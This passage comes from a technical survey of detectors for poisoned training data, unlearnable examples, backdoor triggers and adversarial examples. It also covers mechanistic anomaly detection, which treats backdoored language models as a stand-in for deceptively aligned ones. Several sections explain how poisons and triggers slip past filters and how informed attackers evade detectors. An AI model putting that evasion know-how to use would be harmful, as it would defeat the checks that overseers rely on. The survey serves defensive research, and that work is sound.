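In the earlier *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied poisons that maximise a linear classifier's error. They call these poisons "adversarial examples", but the attack is on the training data. One of their detectors measures the distance from a training item to its fifth-nearest neighbour among trusted examples with the same label. It deletes the item if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the trusted examples themselves.

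The filter works because the most damaging poisons lie at the edge of the permitted range, since a linear classifier's loss on a poison can grow without limit as the poison's features grow. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, adding 20% poisons raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering reduced it to 7.0%. For spam, the error rose from 11.2% to 19.5% and fell to 11.4% after filtering. These tests used as many trusted examples as clean training examples, so the defender could have trained on the trusted examples alone. The filter would be more useful with a small trusted set and a large untrusted one.

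Randomly flipping labels did less damage to the spam filter but was harder to detect. With 20% of labels flipped, the error was 18.0%, and filtering only reduced it to 14.9%. A flipped label is wrong by definition, but a detector can catch it only if the feature space separates the classes. Paudice and colleagues compared emails by the words in them, and good emails and spam probably overlap in that space much more than frogs and ships do in a trained network's last layers.

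### Poisons that agree with their labels

Peri and colleagues measured distances with networks trained on clean data. If the network has already trained on the poisons, their features may no longer conflict with their labels. In the frog and airplane experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, retraining all the layers moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs.

Training from scratch also makes these attacks much less effective. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained an 18-layer network from random starting weights. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time, and an improved polytope attack, which places the target at the centre of the poisons, succeeded 3.75% of the time. Their own attack, which doesn't place the poisons near the target, succeeded 90% of the time.

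Their method, gradient matching, chooses perturbations so that the gradient of the training loss on the poisons points in the same direction as the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. A small training step of size α changes the loss on the target by about

−α ∇L_target · ∇L_train

so if the two gradients point in similar directions, ordinary training also teaches the network to misclassify the target. The poisons were distributed like clean images in feature space, and filters did little better than guessing.

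These poisons may still be detectable with other measurements. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that the gradients of the poisons responsible for an attack became isolated from those of other examples early in training. These poisons did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so removing examples by those measures mostly discarded clean data.

Poisons can also pass Deep k-NN when enough of their nearest neighbours are other poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), whose attack is the improved polytope above, tested the filter on a set of 500 images. With five poisons, k = 10 reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 0. With ten poisons, it reduced the rate only from 57.75% to 26.5%, and k = 22 was needed to reduce it to 0.25%. A larger k doesn't help if poisons outnumber the clean images in the target's class, and in that case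 most poisons passed. The filter was also weaker when the target belonged to none of the training classes, because the poisons then had no large group of differently labelled images around them.

The poisons of Fowl and colleagues could evade detection for a similar reason. In a clean network, an image of a hen perturbed towards "ostrich" conflicts with its label. But if the attacker perturbs every hen in the same way, the image's neighbours are probably other altered hens with the same label. A network trained on the poisons wouldn't show a conflict either, since the victim networks gave the listed label to at least 99.9% of them. Images perturbed to minimise the loss should agree with their labels from the start.

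### Detecting unlearnable examples

Unlearnable examples can be detected by the cues added to them, because those cues are so easy to learn. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the perturbations from four attacks were almost linearly separable, so a linear classifier could identify the label from the perturbation alone. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) therefore train a linear or two-layer network on the suspect dataset and flag the dataset if training accuracy exceeds a limit such as 70%. A linear network reached only 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10. When they added one fixed random pattern per class, changing each pixel by 8/255, a linear classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 images right.

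Another proposed detection method adds 0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which destroys much of the picture but not the poison's cue. After this shift, accuracy on held-out poisoned images stayed above 90% for five kinds of unlearnable data, but accuracy on clean data fell sharply.

Both tests evaluate a whole dataset and can't identify individual poisoned images. They can also miss a dataset that is only partly poisoned. If 20% of CIFAR-10 were unlearnable and a linear network fitted all of that part and 46.5% of the rest, its accuracy would be about 57%, well below the limit.

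Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, look for individual unlearnable images in datasets that also contain clean ones. They train a network on a random half of the data and stop early, when it has learned the cues in the unlearnable images but little about the clean ones. They then test it on the other half and treat as clean any image it misclassifies. These images get new labels, such as "clean cat" for a cat, so the next network has 20 classes instead of ten and learns to keep clean images apart. After several rounds, an extra step recovers unlearnable images that the filter mistook for clean. The process stops when a round relabels fewer than 2% of the images.

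They compared this method with Deep k-NN and with TeCo, the corruption test for triggered inputs. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method correctly classified as clean or unlearnable. The perturbations in every column but the last minimise the loss. The last column uses autoregressive perturbations, which are more complex and aren't linearly separable.

| Poisoning rate | Same verdict for every image | Deep k-NN | TeCo | Iterative filtering | Iterative filtering (autoregressive) |
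|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 83.3 | 78.7 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 69.9 | 49.5 | 88.9 | 60.0 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 74.4 | 51.1 | 95.9 | 40.8 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 43.2 | 51.2 | 98.1 | 82.4 |

Iterative filtering worked well on the loss-minimising perturbations when they were common, but at a poisoning rate of 20% it was only slightly better than calling every image clean. On autoregressive perturbations, it was never much better than calling every image clean or every image poisoned.

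Yu, Zheng and colleagues also report a half total error rate, which they define as the average of two error rates. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 tests, the half total error rate was 17.5% for iterative filtering, 38.5% for Deep k-NN and 50.1% for TeCo. However, the two error rates they list are consistent with their accuracies only if they are the share of flagged images that were clean and the share of unflagged images that were poisoned, which is not how the paper defines them. If they were calculated this way, iterative filtering caught fewer than a fifth of the loss-minimising poisons at a poisoning rate of 20%, despite a reported half total error rate of 11.4%.

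This comparison also comes closest to directly testing run-time detection methods on such training data. TeCo did no better than guessing, which Yu, Zheng and colleagues suggest is because a trigger changes the model's prditction, while an unlearnable perturbation doesn't have to. They also ran Deep k-NN, which began as a check on adversarial examples, but in a version adapted to training labels. Few studies have directly tested unmodified adversarial-example detectors on these poisons, and recent work has mostly pursued other kinds of defence. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) lists defences such as data augmentation and purification, all of which alter the images or the training instead of detecting the poisons.

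How much detection matters depends on how much the poisons hurt accuracy when mixed with clean data. Training on CIFAR-10 with half the images replaced by Fowl and colleagues' poisons gave 92.20% accuracy, compared with 92.48% from the clean half alone, so the poisons didn't help but did almost no harm. Newer poisons can do more damage. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adding unlearnable examples to a clean half lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%.

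A defender can clean the flagged images instead of discarding them. With 80% of CIFAR-10 unlearnable, Yu, Zheng and colleagues used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the perturbations. Average accuracy was 87.5% without cleaning, 85.9% when they cleaned every image and 90.6% when they cleaned only the flagged ones. Flagged images may also be useful for other tasks. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) found that networks trained on unlearnable examples still did well at dividing a picture into its parts.

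## Testing a detector in the other setting

Jin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether detectors built for adversarial examples also catch inputs with backdoor triggers. Three of their four detectors worked without reversing how the score was interpreted. The fourth worked only after they reversed the direction of its score and disturbed the model more strongly. Two other methods, which rely on mild changes to the input, failed. Researchers have run few such tests since, and nearly all apply an adversarial-example detector to poisoning rather than the reverse.

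### Four detectors and four backdoored models

The four models recognised digits, traffic signs and faces. For the digits, Jin and colleagues pasted a white square onto 6,000 of the 60,000 training images and labelled them all "1". For the traffic signs, they used a network that other researchers had already backdoored with a white square. The other two models shared the same 16-layer architecture and recognised the faces of 83 celebrities. One was trained with a square as its trigger and the other with a watermark spread over the whole picture. All the triggers worked almost every time.

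Jin and colleagues made the adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detectors' scores on these examples differed between the two face models, so they apparently attacked the backdoored networks rather than clean ones.

The four detectors were kernel density, LID, the weight-noise test of Wang, Dong and colleagues, and label switching. Kernel density and LID compared each input only with clean examples of the class the model predicted. Label switching checked whether an input's apparent class changed as the input passed through the network.

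### Label switches between layers

Katzir and Elovici proposed label switching in 2019 to catch adversarial examples. The defender uses clean images to build a small classifier for each layer. Jin and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to 100 dimensions and chose the label by a vote among the five nearest clean examples.

The defender then measures how often clean images change label between one layer and the next. If pᵢ is that share at step i, and yᵢ is the label at layer i, the score is

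LL(x) = Σ log[½ + s(½ − pᵢ)], with s = 1 if yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ and s = −1 if not

The bracket equals 1 − pᵢ when the label stays the same and pᵢ when it switches. The score is therefore the log-probability of the observed pattern of switches in a clean image, assuming the steps are independent, and a low score marks an attack.

Suppose clean images switch labels 10% of the time at each of three steps. An input that never switches scores 3 ln 0.9, or about −0.32. An input that switches once scores 2 ln 0.9 + ln 0.1, or about −2.51. A switch lowers the score more at steps where clean images rarely switch. It adds −0.92 at a step where 40% of them switch, but −4.61 at a step where only 1% do. In most networks the early layers are less certain, so a late switch is more suspicious.

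The method must examine at least one layer before the input's apparent class changes. For the face models, Jin and colleagues used only the last five layers because the first convolutional layers held no useful information about the class. If an attack had already changed the apparent class by the first of those five layers, the method would find no switch and the input would look clean.

A later backdoor detector, *TED++* (2025), relies on the same pattern. It follows each input through the network's layers and flags those that start near one class and shift towards the attacker's class in deeper layers. It assumes access to as few as two clean examples per class, whereas Jin and colleagues assumed a plentiful supply.

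### Results on both attacks

The table gives the AUROCs. "Adversarial" means Carlini and Wagner's attack and "triggered" means inputs with the backdoor trigger.

| Model | Attack | Weight noise | Label switching | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Adversarial | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| Digits | Triggered | 0.927 | 0.999 | >0.999 | 0.967 |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.907 |
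| Traffic signs | Triggered | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Faces, watermark | Adversarial | 0.849 | 0.945 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
| Faces, watermark | Triggered | 0.808 | 0.957 | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Faces, square | Adversarial | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| Faces, square | Triggered | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.877 |

Triggered inputs were easier to detect than adversarial examples in ten of the 16 comparisons, equally easy in one and harder in five, so the abstract's claim that these methods detect triggered inputs more accurately is too general. The average score was higher on triggered inputs than on adversarial examples for kernel density (0.92 vs. 0.81), label switching (0.97 vs. 0.93) and LID (0.90 vs. 0.88), but lower for the weight-noise test (0.88 vs. 0.92). Two of the ten gains, both for label switching on faces, are only 0.012 and 0.004, and another sample of images could reverse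 them.

Kernel density gained the most, rising from 0.80 to 0.99 on traffic signs. An input can be far from the class boundary and also far from the clean members of the class, so this gain is consistent with the expectation that triggered inputs land deep inside the wrong class. The network has learned the trigger as a feature that no real speed-limit sign has, so it can assign the label with high confidence while placing the input where few clean signs lie. That would explain why the same triggered inputs look unusually safe in a noise test but unusually suspicious in a density test.

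The watermark was the exception. Kernel density's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on it and LID's from 0.85 to 0.76, while label switching's rose slightly. Jin and colleagues point to the fact that the watermark covers the whole image, but they don't explain why that would bring watermarked faces closer to clean ones. The network and the celebrities were the same as for the square, so the trigger probably made the difference. Testing kernel density only on the square would have overestimated its performance on the watermark, since its AUROC was 0.996 on the square and 0.709 on the watermark.

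Unlike on CLIP's training data, LID never reversed in these tests, presumably because Jin and colleagues compared every input only with clean examples.

### Which parts of each detector carried over

| Detector | Direction for triggered inputs | Threshold for triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Label switching | Same | Probably similar, since both attacks score alike |
| Kernel density | Same | Same, as proposed |
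| LID | Same | Same, as proposed |
| Weight noise | Reversed | New, with stronger noise |
| Dropout | Reversed | New, with more neurons switched off |
| Feature squeezing | No useful signal | None |

The entries for a shared threshold are weaker evidence than they look. Jin and colleagues propose one threshold for both attacks with kernel density and LID, but they report AUROCs, not the share of each attack caught at one fixed threshold. On traffic signs, a density threshold strict enough to catch adversarial examples would probably catch the triggered inputs too, because those lie further out, but a threshold chosen to catch triggered inputs could miss many adversarial examples. With the watermark, a threshold chosen to catch adversarial examples could instead miss many triggered inputs.

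For the weight-noise test, Jin and colleagues used 100 altered copies of the model per noise setting. The strong setting used a noise factor of 0.65 on every model, but the factor in the light setting, used for adversarial examples, varied from 0.2 to 0.35 between models. Even with the direction reversed, they put the detection rate for triggered inputs at only 80–90%, because some triggered inputs lie near the decision boundary and change label as easily as clean inputs do.

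Dropout behaved similarly on traffic signs and faces but failed on digits. Jin and colleagues argue that only a few neurons carry the backdoor in the small digit network, so switching neurons off at random disrupts the response to the trigger as often as it disrupts an ordinary prediction.

Region-based classification, a defence Cao and Gong proposed in 2017, failed as well. It adds noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. This usually gives the correct label for an adversarial example close to the decision boundary, but most noisy copies of a triggered input still get the attacker's label. Feature squeezing failed because smoothing the image left the trigger intact and barely changed the prediction. Reversing the test to flag inputs whose predictions change little would not have helped at that strength, since mild smoothing barely changes most clean predictions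 either.

Jin and colleagues conclude from this that methods that transform the input generally fail against backdoors. This conclusion is too broad, because STRIP and SCALE-UP also transform the input and catch many triggers.

The tests also slow the model down. Without them, a prediction took 1.5 to 8 milliseconds. Label switching added about 6 milliseconds for digits and 50 for faces, and the weight-noise test added 230 to 440. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable for tasks with little traffic, which would exclude most video.

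### Limits of the comparison

These results all concern inputs at run time, so the high AUROC for kernel density doesn't show that it would find the 6,000 altered digits among the 60,000. The model had trained on those digits, and the defender would need a separate set of clean digits for the comparison.

They also tested only one attack of each kind. Carlini and Wagner's attack usually stops soon after crossing the decision boundary, which favors a test based on fragile predictions. Both that test and LID would probably do worse on adversarial examples pushed further into the wrong class. The backdoor triggers were all fixed patterns, and none warped the image or changed from input to input.

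Jin and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset by experiment. The bandwidth for kernel density was 1.2 for digits, 0.1 for traffic signs and 0.5 for faces, and the number of neighbours for LID ranged from 10 to 30. Defenders who have never seen the trigger can tune a detector on clean images and adversarial examples they generate themselves, but not on the triggered inputs it must detect.

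Pu and colleagues trained a small network to separate clean inputs from adversarial examples by their noise-sensitivity scores. They had to drop this network when they applied the score to backdoors, because a defender can't produce examples of an unknown trigger.

In Pu and colleagues' tests on adversarial examples alone, a detector trained on the one-step gradient attack had an AUROC of 0.999 against Carlini and Wagner's attack on one CIFAR-10 network, but only 0.893 against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. They attribute the lower AUROC to the mismatch between that attack and the noise in their score, which covers the whole image. A patch trigger also changes a few pixels a lot, so some of the accuracy that a detector loses on triggered inputs may come from the shape of the change rather than from poisoning.

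### Do adversarial examples use the backdoor?

Transfer is also harder to measure when the adversarial examples are made on a backdoored network. The attack searches for any weakness that changes the label, including the backdoor. If it finds the backdoor, the network processes the adversarial example and the triggered input in the same way, so detecting both is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

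*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for this overlap. It found that a single direction in the activations of a backdoored vision transformer largely controls the backdoor. Moving an input's activations along this direction triggers the attack, and removing the direction disables the attack. The researchers then made adversarial examples by changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting shift in activations and the backdoor direction. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

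The answer depended on the trigger. For two faint triggers, WaNet's slight warp and BPP, adversarial examples that ended up in the attacker's target class had moved along the backdoor direction in the middle layers more than those in other classes had. For a visible patch, similarity to the backdoor direction rose only in the final layers and stayed lower, which probably reflects the predicted class and not the backdoor. According to the researchers, a perturbation too faint to see can imitate a faint trigger but not a visible patch.

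In most of these models, few adversarial examples ended up in the backdoor's target class. An even spread across the 100 classes would put about 1% there. The share was 1.9–4.1% for WaNet, depending on the poisoning rate, and 0.2% when the trigger was a second image blended into the input. In most cases, then, the two attacks used different weaknesses.

The result was clearer when the adversarial attack started from triggered images. The attack returned 20–50% of them to their original class. The shift in their later layers ran against the backdoor direction, often with a cosine similarity below −0.5, even for images that did not return to their original class. This suggests that the attack has to undo the backdoor first, which would explain why it needs more steps on a triggered image than on a clean one. Some backdoor detectors measure this difference.

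*InverTune* (2025) compared the two attacks in models that match images with text. Triggered images formed a cluster separate from clean images of the target class, and adversarial examples stayed far from that cluster. A detector that has learned where triggered images lie would therefore miss most adversarial examples. A detector that measures distance from clean images has a better chance of catching them, because it can work even when the two attacks move images to different places.

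### Patch detectors on poisoned pictures

Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors from other fields on poisoned images for object detection. They blended a colourful square of 25 by 25 pixels into images of 320 by 320 pixels, at a random position, so that it covered 0.6% of each image. Each test image appeared once with the square and once without.

PAD was built to find and remove adversarial patches. It looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the picture and needs no clean data. PaDiM was built to find defects in factory products by comparing parts of an image with the same parts of normal images. AutoDetect, the researchers' own method, uses an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct a picture, then looks for the region with the largest average error. The table gives the AUROCs on two collections of everyday photographs and on the researchers' own images of military and civilian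 vehicles.

| Detector | Built for | MS COCO | VOC2007 | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | Adversarial patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | Factory defects | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| AutoDetect | Poisoned images | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |

Three other factory detectors did no better than guessing on MS COCO. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that these methods need normal images to be nearly identical, as photographs from a production line are. Because of memory limits, they also trained PaDiM on only a tenth of the MS COCO training images and one of the other detectors on a twentieth, which probably hurt the results.

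PAD's results are harder to interpret because Liezenga and colleagues did not run it on adversarial patches in the same pictures. It worked well on vehicles and poorly on everyday scenes, and the drop could come from the move to poisoning or from more cluttered photographs. PAD never uses the model, so it would give the same score to identical-looking patches in either attack. The photographs and the look of the patch are therefore the more likely causes.

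They also cite results for TRACE, another detector of adversarial patches, on the same kind of backdoor attack. TRACE flags a picture if its detected objects stay unusually consistent when the background changes. Its AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.94 with one object detector but 0.85 and 0.77 with another. TRACE treats a steady prediction as a sign of an attack, just as STRIP does for triggers. The reversal of direction that Jin and colleagues found may therefore apply to faint perturbations but not to adversarial patches, which have to keep working in changing scenes.

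AutoDetect's performance depends heavily on patch size. It averages the error over 25 by 25 pixel squares, so a 10 by 10 patch fills only 16% of a square and averaging dilutes its error. On MS COCO, the AUROC was 0.50 for patches 10 pixels wide, 0.80 for 20 and 0.97 for 25. Using smaller squares raised the AUROC for the smallest patch only to 0.63.

Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can do much harm. But when they poisoned 30% of the training images in an attack on one object detector, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size, at 39%. However, the poisoned models often put clean images in the target class at similar rates, so the wrong labels may have done more damage than the patch.

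### One perturbation used for both attacks

Malware allows a cleaner comparison. Programs change over time, so defenders pair the malware classifier with a drift detector, which selects programs unlike the training data for a person to inspect. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked the two together. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labeled a malicious program harmless and the drift detector didn't select it. In most tests the defender could inspect 500 programs, about 8% of the new programs in one dataset.

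They computed one perturbation and used it in both attacks. For evasion, they added it to malicious programs and ran these through clean models. For poisoning, they added it to correctly labeled harmless programs in the training data and later used it as the trigger. The two tests therefore differ mainly in whether the models had trained on the perturbation. Jin and colleagues' comparison lacks the control of using the same perturbation in both attacks.

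One of the drift detectors uses an autoencoder and measures how far a program lies from the centre of its class. A stronger perturbation fooled the classifier more often but could make evading this detector less likely, because the altered programs no longer resembled any harmless program. Adding more poisons could also make evasion less likely. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the autoencoder must keep the poisons apart to reconstruct each one, and it moves them outwards because there is little room near the centre of the harmless class. Extra poisons had the same effect on a second drift detector when it was built on an autoencoder.

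That second detector measures a program's distance from the boundary between the classes and treats a program far from the boundary as normal. Strong perturbations evaded it more easily. As with images, then, an attacked program could be abnormally far from clean examples but still look normal by its distance from the boundary. Yang and colleagues report how often each attack fooled the classifier and how often it got past both defences, but not how often the drift detector alone would have caught it.

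### What a sound test needs

A test of transfer should run both ways. STRIP, for instance, would probably pass ordinary adversarial examples and might catch adversarial patches, but Jin and colleagues tried only detectors that came from the adversarial side. The comparison should also hold everything else constant. A reasonable design would be:

1. Train a clean network and a backdoored one with the same architecture on the same images.
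2. Set the detector's parameters and threshold using clean images only, so that it flags 1% of them.
3. Without changing anything, measure the share it catches of adversarial examples on each network and of triggered inputs on the backdoored one.
4. Match the shape of the changes, comparing patches with patches and faint perturbations with faint triggers.
5. Repeat the test with a detector that was built for poisoning.

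Testing the detector on adversarial examples for the clean network shows how well it performs when there is no backdoor. If it performs much better on the backdoored network, the adversarial attack may have been using the backdoor.

Estimating the false positive rate at the fixed threshold requires enough clean images. Jin and colleagues plotted their score distributions from 500 examples of each kind. With 500 clean images, a detector whose actual false positive rate is 1% would flag five on average, and anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. If a detector flagged none of the 500, its actual rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that a detector flags fewer than one clean input in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

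Tests of a detector that will filter training data have to include low poisoning rates. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defences against backdoors and found that most tests used rates of 1% or 5%. Their own experiments used rates from 0.5% to 20%. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and networks, the attack success rate rose over this range from 41% to 95% with spectral signatures as the defence, and from 49% to 84% with SCALE-UP. Part of the increase must come from the attacks themselves, which grow stronger with more poisons. The lowest rate tested, 0.5%, is still 50 times the 0.01% that was enough to backdoor CLIP.

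The poisoning rate also matters for run-time detectors. Jin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the digits, which gives the network many examples of the trigger. A network trained on only a few poisons may respond to the trigger less confidently, which would weaken the signal for a detector that relies on steady predictions.

The triggers used in a test should differ in where they are hard to notice, and adding more similar patches doesn't achieve this. Abad and colleagues note that WaNet is hard to notice in the image but stands out in feature space, while the opposite is true of another attack, Adap-Blend. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how well hidden their attacks were. The choice of data matters as much. Of the defences, 73% had been tested only on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and several that did well on digits failed on ImageNet.

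Abad and colleagues kept every defence at its default settings, reasoning that a defender can't tune for an unknown attack. They concede that this probably understates how well some of the defences can work. They also repeated one experiment ten times with the same attack and network. For more than half the defences, the attack's success rate after the defence was applied varied widely between runs. A difference between two settings therefore means little unless it is larger than the variation between runs in the same setting.

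### Attackers who know the detector

Both kinds of detector have lost accuracy against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) states that researchers had found adversarial-example detectors vulnerable to well-crafted attacks, but it still describes them as worth adding to a robust classifier. The noise test of Yu, Hu and colleagues and the poison detector ASSET both caught far fewer attacks when the attacker planned for the detector.

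Abad and colleagues found that only 58% of the backdoor defences they reviewed had considered an attacker who knows the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Jin and colleagues did not report testing any of their four detectors against such an attacker in either setting, so their AUROCs measure detection only of attackers who made no effort to avoid it.

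Good results against an informed attacker in one setting don't show that a detector will work against one in the other, because someone who plants a backdoor can also influence how the network responds to the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* includes a quick check of a model's weights for signs of a backdoor, but warns that an attacker with full control of training could evade it fairly easily. A detector that relies on the network's internal activations faces the same problem when it is moved from adversarial examples to backdoors, because the attacker may have shaped the activations it measures.

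## Using one detector for any abnormal computation

The detectors described so far each look for a particular trace of an attack, such as a steady prediction or an isolated point in feature space. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to be more general. The defender learns how a model normally produces its outputs on trusted inputs, then flags any output that the model produced differently. In principle, this works whether a trigger or an adversarial perturbation caused the difference. Some versions work very well on backdoors, but researchers have tested them much less on adversarial examples.

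### The usual output for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to replace it with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The defender can't tell the two cases apart from the output, so they have to look for the difference in the model's computation.

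Let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output and E[f] its average on trusted data. For a new input x*, the defender asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] has the same causes as the variation on trusted data. An odd input can pass this test if the model handles it normally. An ordinary input can also fail. For example, in the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, a poison makes the network call an unaltered fish photo a dog, and a detector that examines the reason for the answer might catch this.

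Researchers have no agreed definition of a "reason", so they rely on test cases. Christiano suggested starting with backdoors, because they are easy to create and make it easy to check whether a detector works. The underlying worry is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center compares backdoors to deceptive alignment but warns that its backdoor results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

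Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, suggests that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in than backdoors for a deceptive model's misbehaviour. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains the model to misbehave, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave without such training, just as models misclassify adversarial examples without being trained to. This difference affects which defences make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data works fairly well against backdoors, but a deceptive model has already trained on that kind of data and behaves well on it. Adversarial examples are still imperfect stand-ins because an outside attacker has to construct each one.

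### EleutherAI's experiments

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI tested a range of detectors on language models trained to answer in two ways. The group fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice or a similar character, and to follow a faulty rule if the prompt named Bob or a similar character. It trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds, so that they couldn't simply rely on recognising names.

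The best detector that judged one input at a time used the Mahalanobis distance between the input's activations and the trusted ones, and its AUROC averaged 0.87. Another detector averaged 0.94 by also using the whole unlabelled test set to find directions that varied more there than in the trusted data. Scores varied widely between tasks. The Mahalanobis detector scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks but only 0.57 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

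EleutherAI also tried measurements closer to the idea of a mechanism. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if they altered the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. One detector based on these estimates scored 0.94 on the task where the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.57. But none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used activations alone, according to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

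The team then applied the same detectors to adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such attacks. On that second classifier, a detector based on the estimated effects of altering activations did slightly better than chance. EleutherAI describes adversarial images as "relatively easy" to detect in its summary, but this fits only the standard classifier. The team didn't test attackers who knew about the detector. So a score that worked on planted behaviour also worked on adversarial examples, in the same direction, but only weakly and on one of two classifiers.

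The results on language models didn't hold up well either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B and found no detector that worked on every model and task. The batch detector's average fell from 0.94 on Mistral to 0.79 on Llama, partly because Llama hadn't properly learned the second way of answering on some tasks. But Llama had learned it for judging the sentiment of a text, and the detectors still averaged only 0.53 on that task.

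EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that success depended largely on the separation

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice and Bob prompts and Tr(Σ) is the total variance. In the tests by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Like other distance scores, these detectors can therefore miss a second way of answering that leaves the activations close to normal. A defender can't calculate S beforehand without examples of the abnormal behaviour. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

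### Tracing a prediction to the examples behind it

Influence functions measure how a prediction depends on particular examples instead of where its activations lie. They estimate how the loss on an input x would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Counting z more heavily in training would shift the weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying by ∇L(x) gives the effect of that shift on the loss for x. If the result is strongly negative, z supports the prediction for x.

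Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, detected adversarial examples by measuring how close an image is in feature space to the training images that most support its prediction. These training images are usually close neighbours of a normal image but tend to be further from an adversarial one. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.95 against each of six attacks. It was trained on examples of the attack it was tested on, which isn't possible for a detector meant to catch any abnormal computation. A version trained only on the one-step gradient attack had AUROCs against the other five attacks of 0.87–0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70–0.93 on CIFAR-100.

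Cohen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the detector, but it lowered the detector's accuracy by only about one percentage point. This was a weak test because the attack kept the altered image close to the training images that supported the original prediction, while the detector uses the images that support the new prediction.

The detector relies on clean training data and would probably miss triggered inputs. The training examples that support a triggered input's prediction are mostly the poisons, which are likely to be its neighbours in feature space as well. The supporting examples and the neighbours would then overlap, as they do for a normal image.

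Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, look for the opposite sign, an input with an unusual number of very influential training examples. A few poisons can change a prediction only if each influences it strongly, whereas predictions on most other inputs depend weakly on many examples. The method needs no trusted data and works even when the attacker leaves the target unaltered, as with the photo of the fish.

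Ordinary influence estimates tend to miss the poisons because training examples that the model has learned well have small gradients and so appear to matter little. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by rescaling the gradients, and often find all the poisons without flagging any clean examples. The choice of estimate also mattered in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), where every method found the poisons among ordinary handwritten digits but only three found them in a harder dataset.

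A defender who has already found one attacked input can also compare each training example's influence on it before and after altering it. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) give the input a random label and blur, rotate or recolour the image. The influence of the poisons drops after nearly every such change, while that of clean training examples shows no clear trend. On CIFAR-100, this pattern distinguished 125 poisons from 49,875 clean images. However, the method can't identify the first attacked input.

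A clean network wasn't trained on poisoned data, so an adversarial example given to it probably wouldn't show the few strong influences that Hammoudeh and Lowd look for. Each of these run-time tests therefore suits one attack. Comparing inputs with trusted examples instead of the suspect training set could remove the conflict, because neither a trigger nor an adversarial perturbation should have much in common with the trusted examples.

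### Functional attribution step by step

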